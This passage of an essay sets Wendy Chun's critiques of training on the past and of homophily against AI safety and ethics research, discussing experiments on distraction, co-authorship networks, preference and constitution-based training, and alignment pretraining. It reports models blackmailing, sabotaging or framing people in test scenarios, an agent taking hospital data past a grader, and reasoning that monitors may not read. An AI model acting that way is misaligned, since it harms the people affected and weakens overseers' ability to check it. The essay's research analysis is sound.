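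Chun comes closest to Gebru and Torres's subject when she discusses *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1990s book by James Davidson and William Rees-Mogg that foresaw a small elite using cyberspace to leave egalitarian economics behind. She argues that this vision still drives many Silicon Valley business plans, but it is about libertarian escape and has little to do with longtermism. Gebru and Torres also argue, without relying on intellectual ancestry, that engineers can't properly test a system for safety if nobody has defined what it is for. A safety researcher could accept that argument while rejecting everything they say about eugenics.

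### The charge of distraction

Gebru is also one of several critics who argue that concern about extinction draws money and talent away from helping people whom AI is already harming. In her 2024 essay *The New Artificial Intelligentsia*, Benjamin accuses the same circle of AI evangelists of presenting self-interest as concern for humanity. The best-known books by O'Neil, Noble and Eubanks are about systems already in use and don't take a position on AI safety.

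A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the charge of distraction, urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a reply from 2024, defends the principle that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before we can safely ignore it. That is a good reason to study extinction risk, but it doesn't answer the complaint that other problems get less attention as a result.

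Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint on members of the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans but including 1,500 from Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to human existence, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were, or how large their impact would be.

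Reading about existential threats led people to rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. It had no consistent effect on their views of present harms. In the second study, the rated impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which gives the critics some support but was just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. In the larger third study, the corresponding rating rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. In every group of that study, people rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

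That last finding doesn't contradict Chun, because she was comparing the end of humanity with the end of injustice, and the survey didn't ask anyone to imagine the latter.

The experiments also can't settle whether talk of existential risk distracts institutions. A few headlines may not change a reader's opinions, while years of lobbying may still change what a government funds or regulates. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open whether funding, expertise and regulatory attention are diverted. Existential risk became prominent at about the same time as investment in AI grew, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests a simpler explanation for both, the release of ChatGPT. The same paper grants that executives who warn of future dangers while resisting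 regulation could well distract from present ones. Testing that would require following budgets and legislation over several years.

### Homophily among the researchers

The two communities also seldom work together, and Chun's critique of homophily may help explain why. The sociologists Paul Lazarsfeld and Robert Merton coined "homophily", for a tendency to befriend similar people, and "heterophily", for a tendency to befriend different ones, in a 1954 essay about friendships in a mixed-race housing project in Pittsburgh. According to e-flux's *Homophily* (2019), they thought it "egregiously misleading" to ask simply whether birds of a feather flock together.

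In *Reimagining Networks*, published in The New Inquiry, Chun explains that the original researchers wanted to know how race affected white residents' participation in mixed housing, and that they used new friendships as a proxy for the project's effects. Merton and his colleagues never published the full study. Albrecht, Chun and Kurgan (2021) went back to the archive for *Living In/difference; or, How to Imagine Ambivalent Networks* and found a more complex picture than the rule network scientists later took from the study.

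Chun objects that network science turned an observation about some friendships into a default assumption. A recommender system shows people what others like them have chosen, which can make them more alike, and the resulting clusters then look like proof that people prefer their own kind. Explaining housing patterns by preference leaves out landlords, lenders and public authorities. Explanations by preference also leave out indifference, since two people may have no tie even though neither avoided the other.

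Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured homophily among safety and ethics researchers, meaning their tendency to write with others in their own field. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then used keyword lists and a language model to select 6,442 about safety or ethics. Papers with keywords from only one list counted as pure and those with keywords from both as mixed; 9.5 per cent were mixed. They labelled each author by combining the scores of that person's papers. Leaving out people with a single paper and linking any two who had written together gave a network of 4,564 authors.

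They report that 83.1 per cent of all collaborations stayed within one field, compared with 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers'. These numbers are consistent only if the calculation used two groups. For every 100 ties between the fields, there would be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, and 491 out of 591 is 83.1 per cent. Yet 51 per cent of the authors in the network were mixed. The calculation must have either left them out or assigned them to one field, so the figures don't show how many people work on both subjects.

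The labels also build some homophily into the measure, because when two people write a pure safety paper together, that paper moves both of them towards the safety label. Roytburg and Miller compared several of their results with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but this can't correct for the problem because shuffling breaks the link between labels and papers.

| | Actual network | Labels shuffled |
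|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths between the fields that pass through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |
| The same for the best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% |
| Safety–ethics pairs connected within five steps | 16.9% | 21.5% |

Roytburg and Miller stress that a few authors connect the two fields. The first two rows show that this would be almost as true if the labels meant nothing, because most paths in the network run through a few prolific people anyway. The third row and the small share of mixed papers are better evidence of a divide. The divide is probably real but narrower than the headline figure suggests.

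Chun's work on homophily raises the question of whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers stay apart by preference or because institutions separate them, though her work isn't about AI researchers. Roytburg and Miller blame separate conferences, funding and departments, which is the kind of answer Chun would look for, but they didn't measure whether any of these caused the split. They could partly test this with their existing data. Four of the twelve conferences cover machine learning in general, and if homophily were just as high among people who publish there, separate venues could hardly be the main cause. Testing the effect of funding would require grant records. Lazarsfeld and Merton had less of this problem because they studied tenants who already lived in the same housing project, so distance was less likely to explain who became friends. Skills may also matter, separately from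 prejudice or policy, since people tend to write with colleagues who can check their work.

### The case for working together

Roytburg and Miller want shared benchmarks, joint conference tracks and an exchange of methods. Safety researchers have tools for examining a model's internals, which could help with the audits that ethics researchers ask for. Ethics researchers have experience involving affected people in design, which could help decide whose values a model's overseers should enforce.

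In *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh question the boundary between AI ethics and AI safety. They review the literature on AI safety and find that much of it deals with practical problems in current systems, such as vulnerability to deliberately misleading inputs. They warn that equating safety with existential risk shuts out researchers who come to the field for other reasons, and may lead people who doubt the predictions of extinction to resist safety measures they would otherwise support.

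A joint conference wouldn't settle the deeper disagreement about whether anyone should build general-purpose AI. Gebru and Torres think the attempt is unsafe in itself, while many safety researchers work for the companies making it. Some engineers complain, in turn, that demands for justice seldom specify what to change in a model.

Researchers in the two fields can cooperate on particular cases without agreeing on that. Chun calls for "difficult, and perhaps counterintuitive, coalitions across disciplines and sectors", though she doesn't mention safety researchers. The agent that took the hospital data would be a sensible first case. A safety researcher would ask why the grader accepted some of the agent's answers, while an ethics researcher would ask who was accountable to the website's owner, and why OpenAI took until August or September to learn of three of the four June incidents it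 disclosed that week.

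## Training on the past and aligning AI with human values

Chun's objection to correlation extends to how developers test their models. They fit a model to records of past decisions or events, then test it on other records from the same past. If the past decisions were discriminatory, a model that repeats the discrimination is scored as correct. Chun makes this argument in *Discriminating Data* while discussing Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that tried to infer voters' personalities. Where the recorded past is racist and sexist, she writes, models will "only be verified as correct" if their predictions are racist and sexist too. Testing on held-back records can reveal that a model has merely memorised its examples, but not that all the records share a fault.

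### Passing a test against the past

Suppose that 100 men and 100 equally qualified women applied to a firm, which hired 80 of the men and 20 of the women. The rule "hire men only" matches 160 of the 200 records, namely the 80 men the firm hired and the 80 women it turned away. The rule "hire everyone" matches only 100. More generally, let a rule accept a share *m* of the men and *w* of the women, and suppose that nothing in the applications reveals which individuals the firm chose. The expected number of matches is

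80*m* + 20(1 − *m*) + 20*w* + 80(1 − *w*) = 100 + 60(*m* − *w*).

A rule that accepts men and women at the same rate scores 100, whatever the rate, and only a rule that favours men can score higher.

The winning rule is also more extreme than the firm's own hiring, which included some women. The exaggeration comes from turning probabilities into decisions. A model that gave each man an 80 per cent chance of a job and each woman a 20 per cent chance would describe the records accurately. A developer who then accepted everyone with a chance above 50 per cent would accept all the men and none of the women.

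Amazon abandoned a hiring program with this kind of fault. As Chun describes it in her interview with The New Inquiry, the program learned from the company's past hiring decisions and took points off any CV containing the word "women". She suggests it could still have served as a record of those decisions. An investigator could use its penalties to see where to look, but not why the hiring gap arose. Women might have applied for different jobs, for example, and the investigator could check that only in the original applications.

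Chun's "only" is too strong, because developers don't have to treat past decisions as correct. The firm could test its rule against employees' later performance, though it would have that information for just 20 women and for nobody it rejected. It could also require equal hiring rates and accept a score of 100. With the hospital tool, changing the label fixed much of the problem. But nothing in the standard test prompts a developer to do any of this. Chun says that work on reducing bias is important, but that when biased results are correct by machine learning's own definitions, society has a problem that a better model won't solve.

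### From predicting words to following principles

Applying this argument to language model training is an inference from Chun's book, not a claim she makes there. The argument fits some stages of training better than others.

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict each next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. Training adjusts the model to reduce the average penalty, and developers check the result on text they held back. A model gets the lowest average penalty when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text, so it would do worse if it gave a common stereotype less probability than its frequency. Chun's argument applies here almost unchanged, except that a model does best on this test by copying the past in proportion, not by exaggerating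 it.

Developers then usually train the model on example conversations, so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing a text. Preference training follows. Raters, who may be people or another model, compare pairs of answers, and developers often fit a scoring model to their choices. If *s* is the score, a common formula is

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*(A) − *s*(B)))),

so an answer with a one-point lead should win about 73 per cent of comparisons. Developers judge the scoring model by how often it agrees with ratings they held back, then adjust the language model towards answers that score highly. If the raters preferred flattery to correction, a scoring model that did the same would pass. This is the hiring problem again, but it is easier to fix. A firm can't rerun its old hiring rounds, while a laboratory commissions its ratings and can recruit other raters or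 give them new instructions.

Some developers also train on written principles. Anthropic set out its own in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends Claude to have. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain one way to turn such a text into training data. They split the constitution into sections and had Claude write situations in which a user wants advice on an ethical dilemma. Claude drafted a reply, compared the exchange with the relevant section and rewrote the reply to fit it. The researchers then trained a model on the rewritten replies.

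Chun's argument is weaker here, because people can use a principle to reject what the records show. Someone who believes that equally qualified applicants deserve equal chances will see a score of 100 out of 200 as evidence that the firm's records are flawed.

The same experiments suggest this can matter in practice. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime, and it misbehaved 22 per cent of the time. Training it on examples of an assistant behaving well in similar scenarios reduced the rate only to 15 per cent. Choosing the examples with the company's preference model, which had been trained on ratings, worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues think this model was poor at identifying appropriate behaviour in such a setting. Training on the rewritten advice reduced the rate to about 1 per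 cent. Without the final rewriting against the constitution, it was 19 per cent.

The records still have some influence, because Claude did the rewriting and learned what words such as "honest" mean from pretraining and earlier rounds of rating. The constitution's list of authors also includes "several Claude models". A model can also apply a good principle badly, as GPT-5.6 Luna did when it cited impartiality while discarding Black participants' reports.

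### Where a model's values come from

Finished models do show consistent preferences. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini 2.5 Flash 5,728 real dilemmas from four advice forums on Reddit. Each had two options, such as moving to a city for fulfilment or staying in a small town for stability. The researchers sorted the values behind the options into four groups and counted which group each model favoured when two conflicted. All three models favoured exploration and growth over benevolence and connection. These models are no longer the newest, and GPT-4o also labelled the values. All three might have nudged someone who asked about leaving home in much the same direction, though the result doesn't show that the advice was bad.

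There is no agreed standard for correct values, either. In *Measuring the Machine*, Johnson (2026) compared answers from PaLM, a 2022 Google model, with those that people in many countries had given to the World Values Survey. On the question of whether they would object to homosexual neighbours, the model's answers were closest to those from Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those from the Netherlands. Anyone who calls that a failure needs a reason other than disagreement with the survey answers, since the model agreed with some of them.

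Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, studied how the later stages of training change a mixture of opinions. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. From these they built eleven sets of training examples, raising one group's share of the answers from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten, and trained three small pretrained models on them by several methods. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of a model's answers that match each group's majority, its agreement score is

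*n*₁ / (*n*₁ + *n*₂).

A model amplifies the imbalance if this score is further from one half than the first group's share of the training data was.

Every method amplified the imbalance on questions that the training had covered, and the choice of method mattered more than the choice of model or groups. Amplification was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. When the models reasoned before answering, their scores stayed close to the original mixture. These results are better evidence for Chun's claim about procedure than the hospital tool was, because the same data produced different degrees of distortion under different methods. They don't show that distortion is unavoidable, since reasoning removed most of it.

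Undoing a preference could be difficult. Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of a Llama model, whose answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. Further training on example answers brought every version back to balance if the new data were roughly balanced. With DPO, which trains a model to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one, balanced data left the versions close to where they had started, and the most extreme ones needed data with a clear majority of opposing opinions. When the training included GRPO, some versions could not be brought back to balance with any mixture of data. Even perfectly representative ratings can therefore leave most of an earlier slant in place. Smaller models trained on the slanted models' answers also acquired their preferences, even when none of those answers concerned opinions.

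Alignment training can also change less than it appears to. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that this training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. One explanation, from Kutasov and colleagues, is that in situations safety training didn't cover, a model falls back on patterns of AI behaviour it learned in pretraining, including some from science fiction. In their experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The experiments used older Claude models, and Anthropic was testing its own product.

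In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of pretraining directly by training four small models from scratch and varying only the text about AI. They then gave each model scenarios in which it had to choose, as an AI assistant, between a good and a bad course of action. The researchers had generated documents for 2,671 of these scenarios and added them to the training data of two models, but they had generated none for the other 1,503.

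| Text about AI in the training data | Bad choices, scenarios with matching documents | Bad choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added, with AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added, with AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples still helped after later training. When both models had received the same further training and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose badly 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained with good examples.

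Tice and colleagues call the harmful version of this effect "self-fulfilling misalignment", which resembles Chun's claim that predictions "program the future", but the mechanisms differ. In Chun's example, a lender predicts that an applicant will default and so refuses the loan or charges more interest. The higher interest may help cause a default, while a refusal ensures that nobody finds out whether the prediction was right. In both cases someone has to believe the prediction and act on it, whereas the descriptions of AI in the pretraining experiment had their effect as training data, without anyone having to believe them.

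The evidence for the harmful effect is also weaker than the evidence for the helpful one. Adding bad examples raised bad choices by six points in the matching scenarios but not in the others. After further training, the model given bad examples behaved better than the one given ordinary text. The results somewhat support the guess that robot stories shaped an OpenAI model's note about not being subservient, but small models answering multiple-choice questions are poor guides to how an agent behaves.

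### Predictions as warnings

Since predictions may help cause what they describe, Chun suggests using them differently, following the example of the climate forecasts she admires. In *On Hypo-Real Models or Global Climate Change* (2015), she argues that people should treat climate models as tools for forming hypotheses. Nobody can confirm a forecast if people act in time to prevent what it predicts, and waiting to see whether it is right would mean losing the chance to act.

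Climate scientists also test against the past. In *On Patterns and Proxies* (2018), Chun describes how Michael Mann and colleagues reconstructed centuries of temperatures from tree rings, ice cores and other proxies. They calibrated the proxies on data from 1902 to 1980, then checked the reconstruction against data from before the twentieth century. Chun criticises the same routine of fitting and testing in *Discriminating Data*. It does no comparable harm in climate science because nobody uses past temperatures as a standard for choosing future ones, whereas a hiring program uses a firm's old decisions as the standard for new ones.

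Under Chun's proposal, an auditor at the invented firm would trace the men-only rule back to the managers who had chosen between equally qualified applicants. Replacing the rule with a fairer one would help future applicants but might not change the managers' habits. Chun also chairs a scientific panel on global standards for AI auditing, according to *Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory*, the University of Copenhagen's announcement of a lecture she gave in 2025.

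Applying the proposal to language models, which again is an inference, would mean testing a pretrained model before aligning it and keeping the results. Kutasov and colleagues give a practical reason to do so. When they trained Claude on scenarios close to their blackmail test, it did better on the test but no better on wider audits. They warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect but removes little of it.

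The comparison with climate models doesn't hold for systems that act. A climate model can't cause the warming it predicts, and people have years to respond to its forecasts. When an agent with access to tools predicts the next step of a task, it may carry out that step at once, as OpenAI's agent did when it downloaded the hospital data. Warnings about agents therefore have to come from tests before release and monitoring during use. Monitoring may be getting harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people may learn less from reading the reasoning it does write out.

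Auditors have an advantage over climate scientists, who can't experiment on a copy of the Earth. They can copy a model, correct one copy and put both through the same closed test, which can confirm a warning without harming anyone. Warnings about AI have their own drawback, since they can end up in the training data of later models. But Tice and colleagues got better results from adding good examples than from removing discussion of AI, so researchers have little reason to withhold warnings.

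### Ethics as something added afterwards

Chun begins her recent lectures on language models by rejecting the usual way of bringing in human values, the idea that adding the humanities to a technology makes it ethical. In the abstract for an October 2025 lecture, the VCU Humanities Center's *Humanities and AI* (2025), she argues that this idea reduces the humanities to a few philosophers, such as Kant and Mill, and can let companies absolve themselves of responsibility by outsourcing ethical work. The Copenhagen abstract calls the formula "increasingly bankrupt". For her July 2026 lecture, announced in Leuphana University's *Large Language Models and the Returns of Critical Theory* (2026), she asks how and why human values matter to AI, and again rejects the answer that ethics is something people add to improve it.

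Her alternative is to study language models as a writing technology, with help from literary and linguistic theory. She finds in both critical theory and language processing the idea that value stems from difference. In linguistics, this means that a word gets its meaning from its contrasts with other words, and a language model also represents words by their positions relative to one another. "Value" here refers to meaning, so a developer can't learn from this idea which moral values a model should have. None of the three abstracts mentions preference training or written principles.

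The pretraining experiments support part of Chun's objection, since they suggest that a model has tendencies before anyone starts to align it. Yet the remedy that worked best was adding about 1 per cent more text, and Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit even when they added it only in the last tenth of the base model's training. Her point about outsourcing is harder to answer with an experiment, because it concerns who takes responsibility for what a company sells.

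In *Approximating Algorithms*, the literary critic N. Katherine Hayles (2022) moves from *Discriminating Data* to conversation with a language model and proposes seven "approximations", or partial solutions, to the problems Chun identifies. They range from eliminating bias to rethinking how people and computational media depend on each other. Hayles accepts that some of them expose the limits of others, but attributes these conflicts to differences in scope and considers all seven useful. On that view, correcting bias in a hiring model is worthwhile even if it doesn't address how talking to machines changes people.

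Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who led the White House's work on its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, keeps the term "alignment" but wants to broaden it. In Nelson and Green's *Thick Alignment and the Future of AI Governance* (2026), a podcast conversation, she describes most technical alignment work as "thin". Her "thick alignment" borrows from the anthropologist Clifford Geertz, whose "thick description" records the relationships and meanings around what people do. Her main example is chatbots that had presumably passed some safety testing before young people began using them as therapists and companions, which in some cases led to suicides. A thicker approach would have anticipated such uses and started the debate about them before release.

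Nelson's precedent for thick alignment is the research on ethical, legal and social implications that began with the Human Genome Project. That research did not stop a Chinese researcher from editing human genes, but it had prepared other scientists so well that they condemned the act almost immediately. Nelson doesn't expect thick alignment to prevent every harm either. For the Blueprint, her team spent about a year consulting the public. Each member set aside two hours every Tuesday to talk to anyone who asked, including rabbis and high-school students.

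A consultation like that doesn't tell a developer what to train on, but its results could influence who rates a model's answers, or they could go into a written constitution. Outsiders can read a sentence in a constitution and object to it, which they can't do with a scoring model's numbers. The company would still decide whether to change the sentence. Nelson thinks companies have a reason to listen, because people are slow to adopt products they distrust.
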